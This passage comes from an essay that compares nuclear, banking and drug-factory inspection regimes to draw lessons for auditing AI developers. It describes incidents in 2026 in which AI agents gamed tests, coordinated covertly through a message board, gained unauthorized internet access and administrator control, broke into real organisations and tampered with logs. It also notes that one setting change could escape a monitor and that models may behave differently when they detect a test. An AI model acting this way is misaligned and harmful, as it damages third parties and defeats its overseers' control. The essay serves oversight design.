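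Nuclear plant operators filed 165 reports in 2024, according to the *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025). Staff screened out 141, analyzed the other 24 and found nine precursors. An inspection finding added a tenth, a generator failure the operator had not reported, so a count based only on operators' reports would have missed it. The threshold for a precursor also varies by plant. A transformer fire at Waterford with a core damage probability of six in a million did not qualify because that plant's threshold was 18 in a million, while a loss of outside power at South Texas qualified at four in a million.

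Precursors are common enough to reveal a trend. The NRC's staff report that the annual number has fallen by about 60 percent since 2000 (King 2026, *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*). Reactor closures explain little of the decline, since the staff found essentially the same decline per operating reactor. They cite it as one reason for a proposed package of changes that would cut direct inspection hours by 38 percent.

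The decline is good evidence that American reactors now have fewer dangerous events, but much weaker evidence that inspections caused the improvement, because no comparable group of reactors went uninspected. King attributes much of a similar fall in serious inspection findings to plant modifications that made equipment failures less dangerous, and about half of recent precursors come from such findings. If inspections did contribute, cutting inspections could reverse some of the improvement.

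The number of precursors is also a crude measure of risk. Hunter found no significant trend in the overall count between 2015 and 2024, and two of that decade's 74 precursors accounted for about 65 percent of the total risk. King acknowledges that the count does not measure the safety of individual plants either. South Texas had one precursor on record before 2024, from 1993, and then had three that year.

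AI developers lack the risk models that make these calculations possible. An NRC analyst can work out what else would have had to fail because a reactor has a largely fixed design, known safety equipment and decades of data on how often pumps and generators break. Nobody has an agreed list of the sequences that lead from an AI incident to a catastrophe, or reliable failure rates for safeguards that a developer may replace within months. AI agents can also search for weaknesses and combine them. OpenAI warns in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident that someone who assesses each weakness separately may miss such combinations. An analyst who multiplied the failure rates of individual safeguards, as if the failures were independent, could badly underestimate the risk.

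### What happened at OpenAI

The Hugging Face incident in July 2026 began with tests of how well OpenAI's models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran the tests with reduced safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It intended the AI agents to work separately and without internet access, but they left messages for one another in a shared internal software service, got online and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that many were looking for a way to cheat on the test.

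OpenAI's staff had several chances to intervene earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and instances of forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security alert led on-call responders to the message board, but they advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5, after the agents' activity knocked out the shared service, responders discovered that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They made repairs, and testing resumed on July 7. The leaders in charge of the response still did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

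Agents were back on the internet the next day and broke into Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. On July 17, OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its data. Staff at OpenAI did not connect the attack to OpenAI's models until July 20, a day after another security alert.

The technical defenses had unknown flaws, but several organizational controls failed too. Warnings did not reach the people who could have put them together. Responders allowed a test to continue, and later to restart, without fully understanding what the agents were doing. OpenAI used automated monitors on many training runs to check models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it did not use them on these tests. It later calculated that the current version of the monitors would have alerted the security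 team more than a day before the breach. The company has since promised clearer rules on who must hear about a concern, who can stop a test and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

A governance auditor could have found some of these gaps in June without discovering any software flaws, for example by asking which tests the monitors did not cover. The auditor would have needed the original records, though. OpenAI's technical report describes the June 27 alert and the decision not to stop the test, but the 16-event timeline in its shorter public account omits both.

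### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Within days its staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had broken into the systems of real organizations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models' instructions described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the environment, had left the connection open.

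Here the main organizational failure lay between a developer and its contractor, neither of which had properly checked the connections before testing or watched the logs during the tests. Some of the incidents dated from April, and the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach by July 30 had not noticed them. An auditor who examined only Anthropic's own systems could also have missed the problem, so audits have to cover contractors that handle dangerous tests.

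In August, before the outside investigation began, Anthropic staff gathering transcripts to share with METR found a set that the company's earlier search had missed, including a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else of similar severity.

Other cases surfaced in the same months. OpenAI had paused an unreleased model after it escaped its test environment and posted to the software site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a Meta model hacked a real company during a safety test. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had meddled with government websites during testing, according to Moon's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*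 (2026).

### Could a regulator count these as precursors?

The incidents fit the general idea of a precursor because controls failed and AI agents did things nobody had authorized, but the harm stayed far below a catastrophe. Unlike catastrophes, they are also frequent enough to be counted.

A regulator would first need a rule for counting incidents. Anthropic reports four incidents, which involved seven test runs. OpenAI reports one, although about 1,200 agents took part. The NRC counts by reactor, so it recorded two precursors when one generator fault in 2024 affected both reactors at the Susquehanna plant. Without a similar rule, a developer could lower its count by reporting several events as one.

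Incident severity would be harder to grade at an AI developer than at a nuclear plant. A nuclear analyst can identify which safeguards remained to prevent core damage after a fault, but an AI developer may change its own account of what failed. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, which are faults in how the models themselves behave. By September, it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what they wrote about their own beliefs.

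A low count may also mean a company has not looked. Anthropic's total rose from three to four because its staff searched more records, and it would have been zero in June. A regulator that rewarded low counts would discourage such searches. The regulator would do better to require the same search from every developer, which is practical because there are so few, and have auditors check how thorough it was. Until someone builds usable risk models, each report could describe in words which safeguards failed, which held and how the company found out.

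### Logs and repeated tests

AI auditors can rerun parts of an incident, which the Texas City investigators could not do. Anthropic restarted its models from chosen points in the transcripts, sometimes after changing the evidence they saw. In one of the July incidents, an experimental model had stopped its attack once it realized that the target was real, and Anthropic had cited this as a hopeful sign. When researchers reran the episode, the model continued the attack most of the time. It may have stopped the first time by luck, which nobody could have learned from a single run.

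Repeating a test can also show whether a fix worked. In a simulation of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. An auditor could ask for the same test after every major change. But the improvement may be smaller in real use, because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation.

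Digital logs let auditors examine far more activity than BP's teams could see in a week, but people cannot read 481 million transcripts. Anthropic used software to narrow them to 9.2 million and had Claude review those. Automated readers also make mistakes, and one type of monitor that Anthropic tested would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI tried to tamper with logs. An auditor therefore needs records that agents cannot alter, and should choose some transcripts for people to read.

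Repeated tests also require access to the right model. Charnock and colleagues note that METR's investigators at OpenAI could not query the model involved in the incident. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation of this kind could take weeks or months. Developers would have to preserve the model and its test environment for at least that long, and let the investigators use them, even after newer versions had replaced both.

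## Do inspectors stationed on site learn more than visiting auditors?

An assessor who already works inside a company when something goes wrong does not have to negotiate access afterwards. The auditors at Texas City had only a week, which suggests another reason to station people on site. An inspector who stays for years can watch plant startups and other irregular work, learn which records to distrust, and follow up when an answer sounds odd. But the inspector also gets to know the staff and may come to see the plant as they do.

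Nobody has cleanly compared resident inspectors with visiting auditors. Research on banks indicates that supervision restrains risk-taking and that examiners who go to a bank find things its reports conceal, but does not isolate the effect of staying there. The longest-running resident program, at American nuclear plants, combines residents with visiting specialists. In 2026 the regulator that runs it decided to rely more on the residents, over the objections of some of its commissioners.

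### Two inspectors at every reactor site

The NRC's staff tried out resident inspectors from June 1974 to October 1976 and judged the idea viable, mainly because it made better use of an inspector's time (Callan 1997, *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity*). In 1977 they compared five arrangements, ranging from inspectors who traveled from regional offices to an inspector in the control room 24 hours a day. They recommended full-time inspectors on site, without round-the-clock cover. The first 20 started in fiscal year 1978, before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, and the NRC planned to have at least one at every site by fiscal year 1981.

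Current NRC policy is to station two resident inspectors at sites with one or two reactors and three at sites with three (*Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program*, 2026). A site should not go more than three consecutive working days without an inspector. Federal regulations (10 CFR 50.70) require the plant's owner to provide office space and give residents immediate access equivalent to that of regular employees, subject to the same security and radiation rules. Resident inspectors at nuclear plants therefore have a legal right to the "employee-like access" that some AI developers now promise.

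Resident inspectors visit the control room, read operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and check that the plant has recorded and fixed its problems. They also talk to workers, who can bring them safety concerns. After an accident or equipment failure, they usually make the regulator's initial assessment. Under the inspection manual, they must prioritize watching work over reviewing procedures and records, the reverse of what BP's auditors did. The manual also requires at least 50 hours of inspection a year at each site on nights, weekends or holidays. Even so, according to the manual, inspectors see only small samples of a plant's activities, which they choose based on risk.

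Most resident inspectors live near the plant, so the NRC discourages them from joining social activities that involve plant employees and requires them to disclose any existing relationships with the plant's staff or contractors, according to an NRC backgrounder. The agency has about 150 resident inspectors, including those at nuclear fuel factories and construction sites.

### The 2026 cut in inspection hours

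On March 25, 2026, the NRC's commissioners approved changes that, with others already made or proposed, reduce baseline inspection hours by 38 percent. Every plant receives baseline inspections, however well it performs. Resident inspectors will stay and take over some of the visiting teams' work. King puts the existing program at 2,012 hours a year for a typical site with two reactors, so a 38 percent cut would leave about 1,250.

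The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* gives improved industry performance, better technology, a 2024 law and an executive order as the reasons. The staff had found that several kinds of inspection took many hours and produced few findings. They also cited the fall in precursors described earlier and the rate of emergency reactor shutdowns, which since 2020 has been about half what it was in the early 2000s. They assumed from the start that every plant would keep at least two resident inspectors, because they valued daily observation and a quick response to events.

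Critics objected to the loss of outside scrutiny. *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown*, a CNN report by Nilsen from before the vote, described an internal document that proposed cutting emergency preparedness inspections by 56 percent and security inspections by 48 percent. Allison Macfarlane, a former chair of the NRC, compared the risk with Japan before the Fukushima disaster, where regulators had in effect let the plant police itself. An NRC employee told CNN that inspectors had found significant safety problems that the plants had missed. The employee did not expect the cuts to cause another major accident, but thought that inspectors would overlook more.

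Two commissioners voted for the package but had reservations about the staff's proposal to abolish a team inspection of each plant's corrective action program, the system a plant uses to record and repair its faults. Crowell, in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, argued that the assessment would be objective only if inspectors not assigned to the site did it. Marzano (2026), in *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*, warned that abolishing the inspection could hide early signs of a declining safety culture, and worried about the extra burden on resident inspectors, who need specialists to call on.

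The commissioners kept the team inspection but removed two team members, narrowed its scope and limited visits to one every three years (Herrera, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). They also moved a 175-hour engineering inspection from every year to every three years, although Crowell and Marzano had both argued for annual inspections. Staff must later assess the combined effect of the changes and can restore inspections if safety declines significantly.

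The small number of findings is weaker support for the cuts than it appears. An inspection may find little because the plant is safe, because managers fix problems before the inspectors arrive, or because the inspectors miss problems. Only the first is a good reason to inspect less. Marzano makes the related point that engineering inspections produce mostly minor findings because they look for equipment that is close to failing but hasn't failed yet.

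### What inspectors notice

An inspector's findings depend partly on the inspector. In *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, Feinstein (1989) used data from more than 1,000 NRC inspections to model how often plants broke the rules, allowing for violations that inspectors missed, and to study how detection rates varied. If inspectors differ in how much they detect, a plant with few recorded violations may just have had a less observant inspector, and an inspector posted to one plant for years can keep missing the same kinds of violation.

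NRC regions once differed so much in the number of minor findings they recorded that the agency issued guidance and training to reduce the disparity, which King reports peaked in 2013. It may have reflected how inspectors classified faults as well as how many they noticed.

The pandemic offers a rough test of whether being on site helps inspectors find faults. King separates minor faults that inspectors identified from those that became apparent by affecting equipment or operations. The number identified by inspectors fell much more steeply than the other group between 2015 and 2020, then rose more as inspections recovered. The staff attribute the low point in 2020 to the pandemic's effect on inspections. One would expect this pattern if plants kept developing faults while inspectors had fewer chances to see them. But reduced presence explains only part of the decline, which began before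 the pandemic, and in 2019 the NRC had revised its examples of what counted as minor.

Banking provides better evidence that supervision changes behavior. In 1983 the regional office that supervised savings and loan associations, or thrifts, in Texas and four neighboring states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and much of its supervisory staff did not go with it. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) used the move as a natural experiment and found that thrifts in the district took on more risk than comparable thrifts elsewhere once supervision weakened. Nothing the thrifts had done caused the move, so the change is easier to attribute to supervision. Texas also had a property boom in those years, so the result depends on how well the comparison thrifts account for it.

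Those thrifts lost visiting examiners, not resident ones. *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision* (Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues, 2021) also shows that visits matter, using a selection process that made it nearly random which Italian banks were inspected on site. Inspected banks became more likely to reclassify loans as nonperforming, which suggests that their regular reports had made the loans look healthier than they were. Inspectors learned something that a supervisor reading the reports would not have known, even though they were not stationed at the banks.

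Inspectors stationed on site can still miss a serious fault. In 2002, more than two decades after the NRC began its resident inspector program, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a cavity through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, down to a thin inner lining. Crowell cites the case as a reminder that individual plants can deteriorate even in a mature industry.

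In the NRC's early rollout, some sites received resident inspectors up to three years before others, which might have allowed a direct test. But the Three Mile Island accident changed the whole industry during the rollout, and its effects would be hard to separate from those of the inspectors.

### Capture and the cost of rotation

Regulatory capture occurs when an overseer drifts toward the interests or outlook of the company it oversees. It need not involve money. An examiner meets a bank's staff daily, relies on them for explanations and documents, and may admire them. Asking them a hostile question can make the next month's work harder.

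After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which kept teams of examiners at the largest banks, asked Columbia finance professor David Beim to examine why its supervisors had not done more. His 2009 *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* described supervisors who deferred too much to the banks and were slow to press their concerns. Employees feared speaking up, and decisions waited for consensus. One person told Beim they had seen capture set in within three weeks on the job. The report shows that good access is of limited use if examiners hesitate to act on what they learn. Because it rests on interviews at one institution after a disaster, it cannot show that resident examiners are captured more often than visiting ones. Much of what Beim found was also a problem in the New York Fed's own culture, which moving the examiners off site would not have fixed.

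Rotation is the usual remedy, and the NRC has changed its mind about it repeatedly.

| When | Longest posting at one site | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| About 1980 | 3 years | To protect objectivity |
| 1981 | 5 years | High turnover and the cost of moving |
| 1984 | No fixed limit | Auditors' warning that forced moves would lose experienced inspectors |
| 1988 | 5 years | Objectivity and a fresh look at each plant |
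| 1998 | 7 years | Savings on moving costs |
| 2025–2026 | 10 years | Difficulty filling posts |

The ten-year limit applies to reactors as well as fuel facilities. The commissioners approved it in September 2025 (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*), and the reactor inspection manual that took effect on July 1, 2026, includes it. An NRC (2026) notice extended the limit at fuel facilities in late June. The agency's public backgrounder on resident inspectors still gives the older limit of seven years.

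None of the recent extensions was based on evidence that inspectors stay objective for longer than the NRC had assumed. In *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, Hanson (2025) supported a ten-year limit because compulsory moves made it hard to recruit and keep residents. The commissioners asked for a later review of the effect on recruitment and retention, but their order does not mention objectivity. Around the same time, the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) investigated inconsistent guidance on residents' postings and objectivity.

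Rotation has drawbacks. In 1983 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, noted that a resident typically needed one to two years to get to know a plant fully. Under a three-year limit, an inspector might spend half the posting or more learning the plant. Families also have to move. The NRC estimated in 1983 that the average resident lost about $7,700 by relocating, and it has since offered bonuses and higher pay.

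In practice, inspectors often left long before the limit. Callan reports that in November 1997, when the limit was five years, residents had been at their current site for an average of 1.4 years and senior residents for 2.1 years. Completed postings would have been longer, since these figures count only time served so far, but many inspectors on duty were barely past the learning period. In fiscal year 1997, 39 inspectors left the resident program, about 22 percent of the total, up from 11 percent three years earlier. Staffing is still difficult, and seven resident offices fell below 90 percent of full staffing in 2025, although NRC staff describe that as an improvement.

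If capture can begin within weeks, the choice between a seven-year and a ten-year limit on postings may matter less than the regulator's other safeguards. The NRC pairs residents with a colleague, keeps them in contact with regional supervisors and sends in inspectors from elsewhere. NRC (2026) guidance also requires residents at fuel facilities to spend at least one week a year inspecting another site. These measures expose a resident's judgment to people who don't work with the same site staff every day. The 2026 cuts reduce the visiting teams just as residents are allowed to stay longer.

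### Does an AI supervisor need a desk in the building?

The legal scholar Peter Wills argued in 2025 that governments should supervise frontier AI developers much as they supervise nuclear plants and large banks. Supervisors would have broad rights to information and the power to delay, change or reverse the deployment of a model. The main argument for continuous supervision is that a developer can train a new model, give AI agents wider permissions or start a dangerous test between two annual audits. Less than two months passed between the OpenAI agents' first known use of the improvised message board and their break-in at Hugging Face.

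Continuous supervision also makes it harder for a company to prepare for the examiner. A company that knows which documents an auditor will request can perfect them in advance. This works less well with a supervisor who can ask for any record and knows the company well enough to choose one likely to reveal problems.

Stationing inspectors on site is expensive, but there are few AI developers to cover. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest American bank holding companies. Teams of 20 at five AI developers would need 100 people, which is fewer than the number of resident inspectors at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Finding 100 people with the right expertise would probably be harder than paying them.

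None of this requires the supervisor to work in the developer's office. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency stations examiners at the largest banks, while British bank supervisors mostly work from their own offices. A nuclear inspector has to be at the plant to see a corroded pipe, but much of the important activity at an AI developer leaves digital records, which a supervisor could examine remotely if the developer granted access.

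Charnock and colleagues nevertheless favor working on site, where they expect evaluators to understand the organization better and get quicker answers from staff. Their most persuasive reason is security, because a developer can let an outsider examine an unreleased model or sensitive code on a guarded computer in its own building, without sending either to another organization. That justifies visiting the office for some kinds of work, but not necessarily being stationed there. Of the benefits they describe, informal conversations are the hardest to reproduce remotely. Someone uneasy about restarting a test might mention it to a familiar evaluator in the corridor but not write it in a log.

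### The embedded assessments of 2026

The assessments at AI developers so far have been visits, even though the evaluators worked inside the companies.

| | METR at Anthropic | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | NRC residents at a reactor site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | March 2026 | July and August 2026 | Since the late 1970s |
| Staff | One person | A small team | Usually two |
| Time | Three weeks | Six days on site | All year, with postings of up to ten years |
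| Subject | Part of the system that monitors internal AI agents | The agents' behavior in the Hugging Face incident | The whole plant, by sampling |
| Main limit | Narrow scope | No ability to query the model or directly access relevant infrastructure data | Small samples and general rather than specialist expertise |

METR's evaluator at Anthropic spent about 15 working days trying to defeat some of the company's monitors, while two full-time resident inspectors at a nuclear plant work roughly 450 days a year between them. The evaluator still found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. One capable person with good access can evidently learn a good deal in three weeks, at least when few outsiders have looked before. Later visits may find less, and the result is little evidence about the systems that METR did not examine.

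At OpenAI, the evaluators arrived after the damage and had six days on site, with incomplete access, to work out what a large number of agents had done. The internal team that saw the message board might have pointed it out to an evaluator who had been there since May, although OpenAI's own responders also saw it and let the test continue. Being on site would have helped only if the evaluator had recognized what the board meant and someone with authority had listened. Escalation rules should set out what happens once an evaluator raises a concern.

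Charnock and colleagues want continuous assessment, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes. They recommend that evaluators have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers, and that developers explain why if they refuse a request. They would accept periodic visits that evaluators can extend, but only until continuous assessment is feasible.

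Some of the protections they suggest for developers would weaken the case for being on site. To guard trade secrets, a company could supervise evaluators and keep them physically apart from work unrelated to the assessment. Evaluators confined this way are less likely to come across problems that nobody thought to include in the assessment, and finding such problems is one of the main reasons to have them on site. Developers can reasonably protect the details of a training method, but an evaluator should at least know which teams and projects are off limits and be able to say so publicly.

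Rotation would also work differently at AI developers. There are so few companies that an evaluator who leaves one may well go next to a direct competitor, so the developer will want a waiting period. But qualified evaluators are also scarce, and long waiting periods would leave posts empty. Knowledge of a particular model may be out of date within months anyway. It takes longer to learn who makes decisions and which teams ignore warnings, and that knowledge stays useful for longer. Staggered postings of a few years, with regular reviews by people from another organization, would preserve more of it than replacing a whole team at once.

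In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed only general support. The two assessments in the table took place before these promises, so neither fulfils them. A developer will have kept its promise when named evaluators are working under agreed terms, can choose what to examine, and remain after finding something embarrassing. Developers can withdraw a voluntary promise, whereas a nuclear plant cannot lawfully remove its resident inspectors.

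Continuous teams would make it possible to measure how much residents and visitors each miss. A developer could have both examine the same safeguards separately before comparing notes. Suppose the residents find 20 faults, the visitors find 10, and five appear on both lists. The residents caught half of what the visitors found, and the visitors caught a quarter of what the residents found. Ecologists use the same overlap to estimate the size of an animal population:

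20 × 10 ÷ 5 = 40 faults in total

Together the two teams found 25 different faults, so about 15 would remain undiscovered. The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every fault is equally easy to find. If some faults are hard for everyone to see, the true number remaining is higher. Residents who have come to share the company's view of what is normal should also be noticeably worse at finding the faults the visitors consider most serious, which would give a regulator an early sign of capture.

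## Do unannounced inspections find more?

Unannounced inspections are meant to let visiting inspectors see a company on an ordinary day, as resident inspectors do. With a few weeks' notice, a company can clear a backlog, hide whatever looks worst, coach its staff and fill in or forge missing records.

Giving notice also has advantages, because the right people and records are available when inspectors arrive and managers may repair faults beforehand. The extra faults found on a surprise visit may be ones the company would have fixed before an announced visit. In that case, the surprise visit makes the company safer than an announced one would only if those repairs would not have lasted.

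Evidence from banks, drug factories and hospitals is mixed. The most plausible explanation is that surprise helps inspectors find more when a company can change the evidence quickly, but adds little when the fault lies in its equipment or organization.

### Bad loans at Italian banks

The Bank of Italy inspects small mutual banks without warning. Passalacqua and colleagues studied these inspections from 2010 to 2017. In an average year, inspectors visited about 77 banks and did not visit about 66 others that were eligible, largely because the Bank of Italy had too few staff.

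Within three months of an inspection, inspected banks increased the stock of loans they classified as bad by about 3.6 percent and their provisions for loan losses by 3.8 percent, compared with eligible banks that were not inspected. The inspectors could read credit applications and the banks' emails with borrowers, which are not in the banks' regular reports.

The surprise visits clearly uncovered hidden losses, but they were compared with no visit rather than with an announced one. Inspectors with an appointment might have found many of the same loans, because a bank cannot make an insolvent borrower solvent in two weeks. Since late 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) has arranged inspections of the largest banks with the banks themselves, so Italy now has both announced and unannounced inspections. But large banks differ from small mutual ones in too many other ways for a simple comparison,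 and Passalacqua and colleagues left the large banks out of their study.

### Drug factories in India

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually inspects American factories without warning, but has generally given foreign ones advance notice. The reasons include visas, travel, translators, inspectors' safety and cost, according to Sweeney (2025), an FDA official. In *Drug Safety* (2022), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, questioned whether foreign inspections were equivalent to domestic ones. It also noted that investigators may depend on the factory for translation, which would weaken even a surprise visit.

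In 2014 and 2015 the FDA tried short-notice and unannounced inspections in India. These exposed widespread misconduct, including falsified quality records, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Republicans Press FDA Over Inadequate Inspection of Drug Manufacturing*. But the FDA had chosen factories it already believed had serious problems. Announced inspections might also have found a good deal there, and we can't tell from the pilot how much less they would have found.

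The FDA then dropped the pilot. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Republicans Send Follow Up Letter to FDA* attributes the decision to a belief inside the agency that the visits hindered closer collaboration with India. This is a critic's account, as the committee's Republicans were attacking the FDA's record at the time. If it is right, the agency ended the surprise visits for reasons unrelated to what inspectors found.

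A second pilot began in India in March 2022 and in China in July 2023. NSF's *US FDA* (2025) reports that by May 2024 the FDA had made 114 pilot inspections in India, 94 of them unannounced, and 28 in China, 16 of them unannounced. The announced and unannounced inspections could be compared fairly if officials decided at random which factories received notice. In April 2023 the FDA gave GAO an evaluation of the first Indian phase. GAO confirms that the evaluation followed the agreed plan but does not report its results.

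In May 2025 the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections to more countries, although it had not finished its pilot. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, later reported that about 62 percent of the planned inspections had been completed. The FDA's announcement complained that foreign companies had often had weeks to prepare, but said inspectors still found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as in the United States. That difference is a good reason to inspect foreign factories but a weak reason to do so unannounced, since inspectors found those deficiencies despite the notice.

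### A randomized trial in Danish hospitals

The best direct test is *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017), which randomly assigned 23 Danish public hospitals to announced or unannounced surveys. In these surveys, outside assessors check a hospital against accreditation standards. Every hospital received the date of a meeting with its management and assumed that the surveyors would start work two days before it. The surveyors did so at 11 hospitals, but arrived at the other 12 about three months before the expected date.

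Teams of one doctor and one nurse scored the hospitals on 113 indicators and produced 16,202 usable measurements. Hospitals fully met the standard in 96.5 percent of measurements on announced visits and 96.0 percent on unannounced ones. Ehlers and colleagues estimated that hospitals did 0.6 percentage points worse on unannounced visits, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.5 points worse to 1.3 points better (P = 0.54). They also found no significant difference on six standards critical to patient safety.

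The trial was designed to detect a doubling of the failure rate, from 5 to 10 percent, and the result makes an effect that large very unlikely. A smaller effect could still matter. At hospitals with announced inspections, 3.5 percent of measurements fell short, so an increase of 2.5 percentage points would mean about 70 percent more failures. The trial therefore shows no clear benefit from surprise, but does not rule out a useful one.

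The announced hospitals also had little reason to prepare, because the researchers had agreed that the results would stay private and would not affect accreditation. Many Danish doctors regarded accreditation as a burden, and Ehlers and colleagues acknowledge that managers may have chosen not to prepare, although they could not confirm this. If so, the trial compared two groups of unprepared hospitals.

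An Australian pilot suggested that more hospitals would fail if surveyors came at short notice. The study protocol *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety* reports that Australia later made short-notice assessment (with 48 hours' notice, for example) compulsory for all public and private hospitals.

### What a company can change before the visit

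An announced review of European banks shows which evidence changes when a company has notice. On October 23, 2013, the ECB announced that it would examine the assets that 130 large banks held on December 31, which gave the banks about ten weeks to prepare. *Stressed Banks?* (Abbassi, Iyer and colleagues, 2020) compared reviewed banks with others, using German records of individual securities and loans.

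The reviewed banks cut their holdings of the riskiest securities by 26 percent relative to other banks, but their riskiest loans by only 3 percent. Loans to struggling companies are much harder to sell than bonds. After the review ended in July 2014, the banks bought risky securities until their holdings returned to the earlier level, but they did not fully return to risky lending. Abbassi and colleagues found no similar pattern at the end of 2012 or 2014, so ordinary year-end adjustments do not explain it.

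This supports the explanation more strongly than a comparison between countries or industries would, because the same banks, given the same notice, changed one kind of asset far more than the other. The explanation also fits the other cases. Staff at a drug factory can forge a quality record overnight, but a hospital that lacks a working system for following up test results cannot build one in a week. The Danish hospitals also had little incentive to try.

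Unannounced inspections would probably have added little at Texas City, where auditors found serious faults on scheduled visits and managers did not repair them. Advance notice also does not help a company hide a fault it does not know about, such as the one an evaluator noticed during METR's scheduled assessment at Anthropic. The monitors covered only activity labeled as coming from Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Charnock and colleagues explain that an AI agent could escape monitoring entirely by changing one setting.

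### When to audit an AI developer

Charnock and colleagues compare four ways of timing an assessment where evaluators are not permanently present.

| Timing | What sets the date | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | The developer's discretion | Easy to arrange, so useful for pilots | The developer may invite evaluators only when it expects a good result |
| Periodic | A fixed schedule, such as every three months | Evaluators can compare results and check earlier repairs | The developer can prepare, and risk may rise between visits |
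| Event-based | An agreed trigger, such as a more capable model or a serious incident | Scarce evaluators go where the risk has changed | The developer must report the trigger, and harm may already have occurred |
| Unannounced | The evaluator's choice within an agreed period | Evaluators are more likely to see normal conditions | Vetting, equipment and staff time are hard to arrange at short notice |

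Of these, they prefer periodic reviews with extra ones after important events. They doubt that surprise adds much when the evidence would be hard for the developer to manipulate. Some practical objections are easy to answer. A developer could vet a pool of evaluators in advance and keep laptops ready for them. In Denmark, the surveyors reported no more inconvenience from unannounced visits than from announced ones.

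Given a week's notice, an AI developer can clear a backlog of flagged activity, tighten the permissions of its AI agents or extend monitoring to a test that had none. It cannot as easily hide what happened in the previous month, provided that the records survive. For example, if OpenAI had switched on its monitors before an audit in July, the tests it ran in June would still have been unmonitored.

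### Choosing a past date instead

An auditor can therefore get much of the benefit of surprise by choosing a past date at random. The developer may know exactly when the auditor will arrive, but not which days, alerts or decisions the auditor will examine. The procedure could work as follows:

1. The developer preserves agent logs, monitor alerts, staff responses and decisions about tests and releases for an agreed period.
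2. Every day it sends the auditor a cryptographic hash of the new records. This is a short string calculated from the files, which tells the auditor practically nothing about their contents. If anyone later edits a record, the string will no longer match.
3. After the period ends, the auditor draws a random sample from a complete index, with extra weight on severe alerts and important decisions.
4. The developer hands over the chosen records within a day or so. The auditor traces each case to its end, checking who saw an alert, how soon, what they did and whether they had the authority to do it.
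5. The auditor compares the index with separate data, such as records of computing use, to look for activity that left no logs.

An auditor sampling OpenAI's alerts from June 2026 could have picked the one that led responders to the agents' message board, and read the advice that the test did not need to stop. The auditor could then have asked the responders what they had understood at the time. A surprise visit in August would have been too late to observe that decision, but the records would still have been there.

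Hashes prevent people from editing records later, but not from making false entries. At Texas City, workers ticked off startup steps they had not completed, and hashing would have preserved those entries. An auditor can catch some of these by comparing what people wrote with what machines recorded, which might show that someone signed an approval before the relevant test had finished.

Employees who know that an auditor may read their messages may write less down. Charnock and colleagues warn that staff could move sensitive discussions to channels that evaluators cannot see, and that sharing documents such as board minutes may expose them to demands from courts. Developers should therefore have to record certain decisions, including any decision to continue a test after a serious alert, and auditors should treat a missing record as a finding.

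Unannounced inspections remain useful for things that leave poor records or that staff can rehearse. An auditor could try to enter a secure area, or trigger a harmless alert at 3 a.m. to see whether responders meet a time limit such as OpenAI's new 30-minute rule. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers could tag evaluators' activity so that staff can filter out false alarms. During such a drill, responders must not be able to see the tag.

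### When the model recognizes the test

Even if the company has no warning of an audit, the model may detect that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test could pass every evaluation and then act differently in real work, without anyone at the company trying to deceive the auditor.

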